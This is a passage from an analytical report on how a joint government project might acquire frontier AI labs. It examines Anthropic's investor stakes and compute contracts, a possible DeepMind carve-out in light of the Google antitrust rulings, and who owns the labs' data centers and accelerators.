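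The sums that Amazon and Google have yet to provide are small by Anthropic's present standards, however. Amazon had $15 billion left to invest at the end of June. Google's purchase at the listing reduced what it may still have to provide, probably to about $20 billion. Public investors paid about $93 billion for shares in the listing, and most of that money went to Anthropic. With that much cash, Anthropic could do without the remaining investment if it missed a target, so the conditions probably matter less now than they did in April.

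Non-voting stock also reduces what outsiders can learn. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic identifies its principal holders and related parties by their voting shares. The parts of the prospectus that disclose dealings with insiders therefore don't cover Amazon and Google, although their dealings with Anthropic are among its largest.

### Do three suppliers cancel each other out?

One reply to these worries is that Anthropic has three large suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with each other. Anthropic (2026) said in May that Claude was the first frontier model available on all three companies' clouds. If Amazon raised its fees or gave Claude worse service, customers could buy Claude from Google, and Anthropic could place its next order for computing there too.

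The suppliers also need Anthropic. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of that total. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the future revenue that Amazon's cloud had under contract in September. Amazon's stake gives it another reason not to harm Anthropic to help Nova, because doing so would lower the value of shares and notes worth far more than the whole $110 billion contract.

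This is a good answer to the fear that one cloud company could dictate to Anthropic, but it works less well for computing that Anthropic has already ordered. Anthropic must pay each supplier its minimum for years, so it can threaten to withhold only spending above that minimum. Amazon also remains its "primary cloud provider and training partner", which suggests that the three suppliers are not interchangeable.

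Competition among Amazon, Google and Microsoft would help a joint project even less. All three would lose fees and contracts if the project took Claude off the market, and they own shares whose value depends on Anthropic's profits. They would have the same reasons to oppose the project, so Anthropic could not play them off against one another.

### An example: a forced sale of both stakes

If a government ordered Amazon and Google to sell all their Anthropic shares, unrelated investors buying them at $83 each would pay about $308 billion, more than three times what investors paid in the listing.

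Because Class N stock generally gains votes in such a sale, the buyers would hold 3.71 billion Class A shares with one vote each. If every other ordinary share is already Class A, the votes on general matters would change as follows:

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' Class F share | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Existing Class A holders | 49.9% | 36.0% |
| Buyers of the two stakes | 0% | 13.9% |

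The buyers' part would be somewhat larger in practice, because other suppliers may also hold Class N stock.

Control would not change, because the founders would still have their majority and the trust would still choose most of the directors. The new votes would reduce only the existing Class A holders' share of the vote. If the joint project bought both stakes, it would own 28% of Anthropic's value but could not win a contested vote without the founders. The new votes might matter later if the founders' stock ever lost its special votes. The buyers' share of the vote would then double to about 28%, easily enough to make them the largest group if they acted together.

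Anthropic could avoid creating the votes by buying the shares itself, but the shares would cost more than all the cash it has, even after the listing.

An order that covered only shares would also let Amazon regain a stake through its notes. Selling its stock would put Amazon far below its 12% cap, so its remaining notes could convert at the end of the next quarter. Amazon would then own about 10% of Anthropic again. To remove Amazon completely, the order would have to cover the notes, and selling the shares from those as well would raise the buyers' share of the vote to almost 18%.

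Anthropic's supply of computing would stay much the same. The sale of a supplier's stake would not entitle Anthropic to end any of the three cloud contracts, so it would still owe Google and Amazon at least $231 billion, less whatever it had already paid. Its models would run on the same machines, and the marketplaces would still sell the models. Anthropic would probably lose the remaining $35 billion or so of conditional investment, since neither company could accept shares in return.

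If Amazon and Google sold their stakes in Anthropic, their incentives as suppliers would change more than their contracts. Amazon now has a reason to treat Anthropic better than an ordinary customer, because it owns part of the company. Without that stake, it would have less reason to give Anthropic scarce chips ahead of its own Nova team or OpenAI, in which it would still be an investor. The sales would also give Amazon and Google about $308 billion in cash before tax, which they could spend on data centers and on models to compete with Claude.

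## Could DeepMind be taken out of Alphabet?

DeepMind could probably be taken out of Alphabet, but a joint project would have to split Alphabet itself, because the lab is part of the company and not an outside partner. Alphabet owns the lab, the chips it trains on, much of its data and the products that use its Gemini models, and no public contract separates the lab's property from Google's.

### The lab's attempts to leave

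Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, an interview with Hassabis, Patel recalls that DeepMind operated for nine years as a separate company inside the group, while Google had its own AI team. People familiar with Hassabis's career at Google say the founders tried to shield the lab from corporate interference.

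In late 2015 DeepMind's founders began negotiating for legal autonomy. They reportedly wanted a "global interest company" with a board of nine: three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If DeepMind's and Alphabet's members each voted as a bloc, either side would have needed two of the independents for a majority. By mid-2017 Suleyman was confident enough to announce a spin-out to the whole staff at a gathering in the Scottish Highlands. The founders also reportedly prepared to leave Alphabet with $5 billion in outside funding, including $1 billion from the investor Reid Hoffman, but never did.

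The talks continued for years. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story, lists a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style legal structure among the lab's proposals. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were working on. Alphabet ended the negotiations in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

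DeepMind's attempt failed mainly because it had little to bargain with. Google owned the company and paid for its large losses. The founders had counted on Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to support them, but he had largely withdrawn from the business, and Sundar Pichai, who was making the decisions, refused. The lab's staff could have resigned, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, but they would have left their code and trained models behind, and no rival cloud company had publicly offered them machines and jobs.

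Even a successful negotiation would have met only one of a joint project's aims. The nine-member board could have let DeepMind make decisions more independently, but Google would presumably have kept the right to use DeepMind's technology.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI team, to form Google DeepMind. This made a separation much harder. In 2022 a buyer could have acquired most of the lab by buying the London company's shares. Today the same purchase would probably leave out much of the code behind Gemini and many of the former Brain researchers, who worked for Google itself.

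The lab moved closer to its parent again in August 2026. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that senior Google Cloud executives welcomed the change because Kavukcuoglu had worked more closely with them than Hassabis had. According to Fortune (2026), London staff were asking whether Google was shifting power to its headquarters in California. If it is, British law would cover fewer of the people and decisions that matter, so Britain would have less to contribute to a joint project than the lab's London address suggests.

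### What a carve-out would have to divide

The US Department of Justice wrote a list of this kind when it asked a court to make Google sell AdX, its advertising exchange. The proposed judgment covered intellectual property, brand names, customer contracts and data. Google could either transfer the intellectual property or grant a perpetual, royalty-free license to it. A license would have been enough because the government wanted a second company to be able to run an exchange and did not object to Google keeping the knowledge. A joint project that wants exclusive possession of the most advanced models would not want Google to keep the knowledge behind them.

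A similar list for DeepMind might look like this:

| Asset | Copy, split or license? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy | Google still has the originals unless it deletes them |
| Staff | Split | People can refuse to move, and may lose Alphabet stock |
| Patents | Split, with licenses in both directions | Google's other products use the same inventions |
| Trade secrets | Copy | Google's remaining engineers still know them |
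| Shared code and training software | Copy, then adapt | The code calls on other Google systems |
| TPU access | Rent, or split the stock of chips | Google designs the chips and allocates them |
| Data from Google's services | Copy old data, license new data | Users gave the data to Google, under Google's terms |
| Gemini in Search, Cloud and Android | License back | Google needs a working model from the first day |

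The weights are the easiest item to hand over. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up four terabytes and fit on one large hard drive.

Staff would be harder to transfer, though money would solve part of the problem. Alphabet pays its researchers partly in stock that they receive over several years, and those who leave early normally lose what they haven't yet received. If 5,000 people each gave up $1 million of stock, the government project could replace it for $5 billion, less than 2% of the cost of buying Amazon out of Anthropic. But the project could not easily match the prospect of further gains, or make anyone stay. California generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there could transfer to the project and return to Google a month later.

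Google keeps most of its code in one shared repository, where programs freely use each other's code. A copy of DeepMind's part would therefore contain thousands of references to storage, security and scheduling systems not included in the copy. JAX, the main library DeepMind uses to write its models, is less of a problem because it is open source and anyone can already run it outside Google.

TPUs are the only item for which a working example exists. Anthropic trains on Google's TPUs as an outside customer, so a separated DeepMind could do the same. But its supplier would be Google, which would have just been forced to give up DeepMind and would want the same chips to build another lab.

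The project could copy the data DeepMind has already collected for training from services such as YouTube, if privacy law and the users' terms allowed it. New videos and searches would still go to Google, and the project would need a continuing license to get them.

Gemini's use in Google's products conflicts most directly with exclusive possession. Licensing the weights back to Google would recreate Microsoft's position in OpenAI. The project could instead run the models itself and answer requests from Search and Android without giving Google the weights, but it would need a large part of Google's data centers. As a compromise, Google could keep the version in use on the day of separation but have no right to later ones.

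### What US courts have learned about removing parts of Google

US courts have found Google to be an illegal monopolist in two cases and declined to break it up in both. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser in the internet search case. Google also kept its Android operating system, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026). Mehta reasoned that Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restraints. The government and a group of states appealed in February, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google has also appealed, and both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

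The advertising case is more useful because engineers testified in detail about how they would remove a working system from Google. When someone opens a web page, Google's ad server for publishers, DFP, decides which advertisement fills each space. Google's AdX auctions that space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for both products and tied them together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year and publish the code that makes DFP's final choice. It also wanted Google to sell the rest of DFP if those steps failed to restore competition.

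Goranka Bjedov, an engineer who had worked at Google and Facebook, testified for the government that 80 competent engineers could do the job. She added that she was "not asking for geniuses" (Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer testifies ad tech software can be feasibly migrated*). Slides of her analysis, which the Department of Justice has published, divide the work into four stages:

1. Identify the components and everything they depend on.
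2. Copy the software to a new environment and change it so that it no longer needs the components left behind.
3. Move the data, test everything and fix what fails.
4. Switch the users over and deal with unexpected problems.

Bjedov allowed 15 months for AdX plus three in reserve, and 19 months for the ad server plus five in reserve. Both schedules start after Google finds a buyer. They also depend on Google acting in good faith, as Vasant (2025) reported in *Google adtech assets can be spun off in 18-24 months*.

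Google's witnesses disagreed. Glenn Berntson, an engineering director, said someone could in theory copy the AdX software but that it "can't run without Google's infrastructure" (PYMNTS's *Google Argues Ad Exchange Breakup Would Disrupt Digital Ad Market* (2025)). The government replied that AdX could use equivalent tools from cloud providers, including Google's own cloud. Jason Nieh, a Columbia University computer scientist who testified for Google, said the work would take five years or more, with no guarantee of success, according to Courthouse News' *Tech exec says she doesn't trust Google*.

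Google had also studied the question privately. In 2020 it began "Project Sunday", which examined how to split parts of the advertising business within Google's own infrastructure, and in 2023 it considered closing parts of the business, as Digiday reported from the trial. In 2024 it studied transferring AdX, its ad exchange, to another company. Google would have kept its source code but given the buyer "reference code" and technical help to rebuild the exchange on the buyer's machines. PPC Land reports that the study allowed up to two years to begin the transfer and up to two more to move all the customers.

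| Estimate | Time for AdX | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Bjedov | 18 months | Government's expert, who left Google in 2010 |
| Google's 2024 study | Up to about four years | Google staff, for internal use |
| Nieh | At least five years | Google's expert |

Google's internal figure is probably the best guide. The people who estimated it knew the systems, which Bjedov had not worked on for 15 years, and they were not writing testimony. But they were working during a lawsuit and gave maximums, so two to four years seems a fair range if the owner cooperates.

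On September 2, 2026, Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), which is critical of the ruling, gives her main reasons. She thought a break-up was too complex and that rules on Google's conduct would achieve the same thing. She agreed with Google that courts do not order sales to remedy illegal tying. She also criticized the government for not having a buyer ready, and thought AI might disrupt the advertising market anyway. Digiday separately reported that she had said during the trial that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. Google could also probably have delayed any sale for years by appealing.

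For six years, Google must connect its advertising products to competitors' systems and stop favoring itself, under a court-appointed monitor. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief" and was still considering its options in mid-September. By late October, Google's appeal was an issue in publishers' lawsuits against it (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). US agencies have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

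The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion about the same business, holding that only a partial sale would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). One of the Commission's reasons was that Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects (PPC Land, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

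### How much of this applies to an AI lab?

The legal reasoning hardly applies to DeepMind. Both judges asked whether a sale was a suitable remedy for a particular antitrust violation, and nobody has found that DeepMind was part of one. A joint project with its own legal authority would not need to show a violation, and the project itself would be the buyer that the government lacked. The rulings still suggest that governments should not rely on existing antitrust law to acquire the lab.

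Model training is easier to move than an ad exchange. Google told the court that its ad systems handle hundreds of billions of requests a day, and every auction has to finish while a page loads. Engineers can pause a training run, save its state, and resume it elsewhere a week later if they have compatible software and enough machines. A project that took only DeepMind's research and training could therefore probably beat the AdX estimates. Answering users' questions in Search is much more like running AdX, so a project that also took over the service to Google's users might not beat them.

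In other ways, DeepMind would be harder to separate than AdX. AdX had its own customers and fees, so the parties could agree on what was to be separated. Google's witnesses doubted that its employees would join a buyer (*Breaking up (Google) is hard to do*). Losing most of the staff would have delayed the AdX plan, but the plan could have survived because other companies employ people who know how to build ad exchanges. A frontier lab that lost its best few hundred researchers would lose much of what made it worth separating.

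Time also matters more for an AI lab than for an advertising business. Brinkema noted that nobody could say what the advertising market would look like in three to five years, and AI models change faster than that market. If a carve-out took three years, the models and training code originally listed for transfer would be obsolete before the transfer finished, and Google would have spent those years learning to do without the lab. The lab would therefore need its rights to the weights and to new research at the start, even if it went on using Google's machines for years afterwards.

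Governments could also copy the court's solution and leave DeepMind inside Alphabet under strict rules, with an independent board and a monitor. This would be far quicker, and it resembles what the founders asked for. But the monitor would have to detect whether a researcher had described a training method to a colleague in Google Cloud, which is much harder than detecting a biased auction. I expect such rules would protect the lab's decisions better than its secrets.

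### Labs inside Meta and SpaceX

Meta's AI lab is also part of a much larger company, which supplies its data centers and uses its models in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A project taking over the lab would face most of the same issues as with DeepMind. It would have fewer outside customers to consider, because Meta has no cloud business on the scale of Google's. The software should also be easier to move, because Meta has trained mainly on Nvidia's chips, which others can buy. The project could not get exclusive possession of the Llama models, because Meta let the public download their weights.

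Elon Musk founded xAI as an independent company in 2023, and it became part of SpaceX only in 2026. By then it had built its own data centers and hired its own staff, so its old accounts and contracts would show fairly well what belongs to the lab. xAI is the easiest of the three to separate, at least until SpaceX integrates it further. A project that also took the data centers might end up renting computing power to Anthropic, a SpaceX customer.

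### Are the people and the weights enough?

Some of the best evidence that a lab can do without its parent comes from people who left to start new companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's model weights and built a frontier lab on rented computers. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime AI leader, resigned to start a public benefit corporation named Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean said that leaving a public company would give him more autonomy, and that the new firm might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (MediaPost's *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In*). DeepMind's founders had negotiated for years without getting that much independence.

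But both groups needed a hyperscaler. Anthropic came to depend on Amazon and Google, and Discovery Loop will have Google as an investor and cloud provider from the start. Even if a joint project hired every DeepMind researcher and copied every model, it couldn't train a large model without tens of thousands of accelerators. The view that a project must take part of the parent along with the lab is therefore right about the need for computing power, but the machines need not be Google's. A project that already had enough accelerators could manage with the people, the weights and the training code, after some months of adapting the software.

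But Alphabet would still have its chips, its copy of the code, and engineers in Search, Cloud and the TPU teams who have worked with Gemini for years, so it could train a successor. To have a monopoly on the most advanced models, a project would have to make Google delete the newest weights and accept limits on what it trained, and someone would have to inspect Google's data centers to check that it complied.

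## Who owns the chips, buildings and power that the labs use?

Frontier labs own few of the machines they use. Large cloud companies often own them, but many belong to data center developers, chip suppliers, or companies that investors set up only to buy chips. A joint project that took over a lab would have to deal with all these owners, some of whom have borrowed against the equipment.

### The layers of a data center

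Five parts of a data center can have different owners:

- Land and building, including the cooling. A developer may own these and rent them out for ten or twenty years.
- Power supply, which means the right to draw a large amount of electricity from the grid, plus any substations and generators on the site.
- Accelerators, mounted in racks.
- Network, the cables and switches that let thousands of chips work on one model.
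- Operating software, which assigns work to the chips, detects failures and translates a model's code into instructions for a particular kind of chip.

The accelerators cost the most. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors lent $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt of Google's TPUs that Anthropic will use, and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of buildings. Per gigawatt, the loans for the chips were roughly three times as large. But the power supply can be harder to replace. Epoch AI points out that a developer with a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order has assets that the owner of an empty field lacks.

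### Sites that mostly belong to one cloud company

Project Rainier, a very large group of linked machines that Amazon built with Anthropic, most closely resembles a typical cloud service. Amazon designs the Trainium chips, owns and runs the machines, and supplies the software that operates them. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. The agreement it announced that month covers three generations of Trainium and includes an option to buy capacity on later ones.

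Amazon also pays to build this capacity before it receives most of Anthropic's money. Sean notes that Anthropic owes the three hyperscalers its minimum payments only as they deliver the capacity. If Anthropic left, Amazon would keep nearly everything and could give the machines to its own Nova team.

Microsoft runs Azure, where OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion, but it rents many of the buildings. By AIStockWire's count, Microsoft has also agreed to pay other companies $70.9 billion for AI computing, which makes it the third-largest buyer after OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's work on Azure may therefore run on machines whose owner has no contract with OpenAI. A joint project that bought capacity from Microsoft would have to check whether another company owns the building or the chips at each site.

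In a similar arrangement, Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for the use of about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to 董's *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单*, a Chinese news report on SpaceX's computing contracts. Google keeps all rights to the models and data it puts on the GPUs. After the end of 2026, either company can give 90 days' notice to end the agreement.

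### Google's chips in other companies' buildings

Anthropic uses some TPUs in Google's own data centers, through Google Cloud. It will use others that Google has sold to a financing vehicle, a company that exists only to own the equipment and carry the debt. Epoch AI describes how the vehicle, named AI XPV Platform, works:

1. Anthropic promises to lease the TPU racks for five years.
2. On the strength of that promise, AI XPV borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors. Funds managed by Apollo, an investment company, lead the group.
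3. AI XPV draws the money in about 16 stages and buys the racks as they arrive.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.

Communications Today reported that Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo business, put in another $800 million of its own money, which effectively makes it the owner. Lenders therefore supply about 98% of the money, and their claims come before the owner's.

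If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom has guaranteed the $30 billion of debt that ranks first for repayment, up to $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while all the loans were outstanding, and the racks then sold for $12 billion. The guaranteed lenders would get the $12 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18 billion they were owed. The unguaranteed lenders and Atlas would get nothing from the sale. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the unguaranteed lenders would recover $2 billion.

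Nobody knows which price is more realistic. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that none of the companies involved has published an estimate of what the chips would sell for after years of use. TPUs may be harder to sell than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer buyers have software for them. Google and other labs that already train on TPUs would be natural buyers, but a joint project might not want any of them to have the machines.

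Other companies own the buildings that will house the racks. Fluidstack, which rents and operates data centers for AI labs, has arranged five sites for Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, in New York State, the developer TeraWulf owns the buildings through project companies that borrowed $3.2 billion. Fluidstack rents the finished buildings for ten years, with two options to extend by five years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack.

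Google neither owns nor rents the buildings at Lake Mariner, but it guaranteed part of Fluidstack's rent there in return for rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. A joint project that cut off payments to Fluidstack could therefore give Google a data center fitted with connections for its own kind of chip.

### The Broadcom lease

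Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, has a second, larger arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic (2026) expects its new TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom to start arriving in 2027.

An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent every quarter. For some of that rent, up to a total of $42 billion, Broadcom can accept notes from Anthropic, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Anthropic can never draw the $42 billion as cash for anything else. Rijo found these terms in a contract that took effect on March 31, 2026.

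The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest compounds quarterly. If Anthropic spread the lease evenly over five years, its rent would be about $6.3 billion a quarter. If it paid $2 billion of one quarter's rent with a note at 9%, it would owe about $2.19 billion after a year and $3.12 billion after five years. At 13%, it would owe $3.79 billion after five years.

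Broadcom could also become a large shareholder, because the notes can convert into Anthropic shares. At the listing price of $83, $42 billion would buy just under 4% of the company. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices, so the actual share could be quite different. Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the financing. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its listing.

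The notes would help little in a crisis. According to KSL, Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once and limit its ability to pay with notes. Anthropic had already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. A project that decided to slow Anthropic down and stop paying rent could owe several years of rent at once on machines it no longer wanted.

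Anthropic would not keep the chips either. It is leasing them, so they belong to Broadcom or whoever finances them, and the owner would presumably take them back after a default. In October 2026 Blackstone and three large banks agreed with Broadcom on $63 billion of financing for Anthropic's computing, with deliveries from 2027, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). The dates suggest that this financing will pay for racks under the lease. If so, outside investors will probably have claims on these chips, as they do on AI XPV's.

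### SpaceX's Colossus and the 90-day exit

Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX at Colossus and Colossus II, data centers in the Memphis area that xAI built before it became part of SpaceX. The first public version of the contract let either company leave with 90 days' notice, as many reports said. Willison (2026) quotes the passage from the document SpaceX filed in May, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same exit right.

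Anthropic and SpaceX still have the right to give notice, but neither can use it yet. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that notice could come only after an initial three months. By October, when Anthropic published its own filing, the companies had amended the deal so that neither can give notice until initial periods end, in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another.

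The contract has also grown. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. If a joint project took over Anthropic on January 1, 2027 and gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would end by about the end of June. The project would pay at most about $19 billion for those six months and could avoid the other $100 billion or so. None of the three hyperscaler contracts gives Anthropic a similar right to terminate.

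SpaceX can leave on the same terms. In June it told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It had a reason to exaggerate, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts. SpaceX now has more to lose by leaving, because one customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion. It is unlikely to give up that income for commercial reasons alone. But if a project took over Anthropic and the contracts ended, xAI could be training its own models on the same GPUs within weeks.

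### Stargate

OpenAI uses the name Stargate for a program of very large data centers that other companies mostly build and run. Oracle is the biggest supplier, with about $300 billion of contracts. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its investors own the buildings. Oracle rents them, installs and operates the Nvidia chips, and sells the computing to OpenAI.

OpenAI's Oracle contract is larger than its Azure commitment. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, including those two and probably about $138 billion with Amazon. Most of these contracts have no published cancellation terms, because OpenAI has not had to file a prospectus. A joint project that took over OpenAI would have to read the contracts to learn which ones it could cancel.

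OpenAI has also committed to six gigawatts of GPUs made by AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, as James reported for Tom's Hardware. Such a commitment determines which chips OpenAI will use, but not who will supply the buildings and power or who will own the chips. The owner may be a cloud company or a financing vehicle.

### The cases side by side

| Site or contract | Owner | Operator | User | Main source of money | End date |
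|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier and other Trainium capacity | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon | April 2036 |
| TPUs in Google Cloud | Google | Google | Anthropic | Google | July 2033 |
| TPU racks of AI XPV | AI XPV, controlled by Atlas | Fluidstack | Anthropic | Apollo-led lenders, with Broadcom's guarantee | Five-year lease |
| Lake Mariner buildings | TeraWulf's project companies | Fluidstack | Anthropic | Lenders, with Google's support for the rent | Ten years from delivery, up to 20 with extensions |
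| Four other Fluidstack sites | Separate project companies | Fluidstack | Anthropic | Lenders ($12.0 billion), with Google's support | Differs by site |
| Hawesville, Kentucky, 401 megawatts | TeraWulf | TeraWulf runs the building | Anthropic | TeraWulf, with an unnamed company's credit behind the rent | 20-year lease; delivery in 2027 and 2028 |
| Broadcom's TPU lease | Broadcom or a financing vehicle | Not public | Anthropic | Broadcom and outside investors | Five-year lease |
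| Stargate, Abilene | Crusoe and investors (buildings), Oracle (chips) | Oracle | OpenAI | Outside lenders and Oracle | Press reports put the wider Oracle contract at about five years from 2027 |
| Azure | Microsoft and its landlords | Microsoft | OpenAI | Microsoft | Not public |
| Colossus and Colossus II | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | SpaceX | 2029, or from spring 2027 with notice |

The end dates for Amazon and Google are when Anthropic's minimum commitments end. The machines may wear out or become obsolete much earlier, and the cloud company would then have to decide what replaces them. At the sites with separate leases, Anthropic will have to decide. Its lease on Lake Mariner's buildings is at least twice as long as its lease on AI XPV's racks, so whoever owns Anthropic in the early 2030s will need new chips for those buildings.

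### How much is lease and how much is cloud service?

Anthropic's future commitments to computing and infrastructure total about $895 billion. Hoffman and colleagues found $417 billion of leases in its October filing, which would be about 47% of that total. The other $478 billion would be mostly cloud services. This split is rough because the $895 billion comes from a later version of the filing, and the two figures may use different cut-off dates.

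A new owner would have different rights under a lease than under a cloud contract. A lease usually covers particular equipment, and the tenant decides what to run on it. Under a cloud contract, the supplier promises an amount of computing and normally chooses the machines. A project that wanted its own guards and monitoring equipment around the racks could start with the leased equipment, though the landlord would still have to agree to changes in the building. With a cloud service, it would need the supplier's agreement for nearly everything.

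AIStockWire could identify $671.5 billion of Anthropic's contracts. Anthropic can't cancel $441.7 billion of that unless the supplier fails to perform. Another $218 billion is partly cancelable, and the SpaceX agreements probably make up more than half of that amount.

Some smaller suppliers depend on Anthropic far more than Amazon or Google does. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, and the yearly amount equals 39% of Akamai's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For Nscale, a young data center company, the yearly commitment is about 23 times its revenue. If a joint project stopped paying Nscale, Nscale might go bankrupt, and its creditors would then decide who got the machines.

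### Who owns the world's AI compute?

Any figure for a company's share of the world's AI compute is an estimate, because no large owner publishes a full count of its accelerators. The counts they do publish are hard to add up because chips differ in speed. Anthropic's one million Trainium2 chips outnumber the 325,000 Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX described in June by about three to one. But a Trainium2's published peak speed is about two-thirds that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and many of SpaceX's GPUs are newer and faster than the H100.

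Oracle and Microsoft are each the supplier for about 19% of the $1.57 trillion of AI computing contracts that AIStockWire counts, and Amazon is the supplier for about 16%. These are shares of future sales, so they include machines not yet built and leave out machines that companies use themselves. They understate Google the most, because Google DeepMind doesn't need a contract to use Google's TPUs. Google is probably the largest single owner today, because it has made its own accelerators for a decade and also buys Nvidia's.

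Hyperscalers may also come to own a smaller share of the chips. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the AI XPV model to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. If they succeed, investment funds will have claims on more accelerators than most governments could buy. A compute survey limited to cloud companies would miss these accelerators.

### What would a new owner of a lab get?

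A joint project that bought Anthropic or OpenAI would acquire the lab's model weights, code, research data and cash, but few accelerators. It would also take over the lab's contracts, if they survived the change of owner. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX own large data centers, so buying one of these parent companies would bring machines along with the lab, though not necessarily all the machines at every site. Before the merger, for example, xAI leased some of its GPUs from an investment vehicle.

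The project would rent the capacity at Amazon, Google Cloud, Azure, Oracle and SpaceX. It could train models there as long as it paid, but the supplier would keep the chips, network and power connection when the contract ended. The project would also rent AI XPV's racks and the Fluidstack buildings, even though Anthropic has arranged its own financing for them and may be the only user.

Lenders could reclaim the assets that secure their loans, which in Anthropic's case include AI XPV's racks and the buildings at the Fluidstack sites. They have no claim on the weights through these deals, because the borrower is a separate company that has never owned the weights. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), when Amazon's remaining convertible notes fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the loan from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.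 That would be a poor choice at today's share price, but it could become attractive if a takeover made the shares nearly worthless.

The lenders mostly want regular payments and have little reason to care which models run on the chips. A project that kept paying the rent could probably keep the racks for the full five years. If it stopped paying, the racks would normally be sold to the highest bidder, which could be another AI lab. To prevent that, the project could repay AI XPV's loans and buy the racks itself, for about $35 billion at the start of the lease and less as Anthropic pays down the debt. It would then own more than a gigawatt of accelerators, but would still rent the buildings and use software that Google wrote.

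## How hard is it to move a lab to other machines?

A frontier lab could copy its models to another company's data center in minutes and adapt its software in months. Finding enough available accelerators would usually take longer, so a lab may be unable to move even if its software can run on any company's machines.

The weights are stored in files, at about two bytes per weight, and are easy to copy. Training data are also files, but they take up far more space.

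Software that a lab builds around one kind of chip is harder to move, including many of the systems that handle broken hardware. Large training runs need those systems constantly. If each chip failed once in ten years on average, a run on 100,000 chips would still lose one about every 53 minutes, and each time the software would have to bring in a spare and resume from the last saved state. Staff who know how Nvidia's chips and networks typically fail would also have to learn how TPUs or Trainium fail.

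### What porting involves

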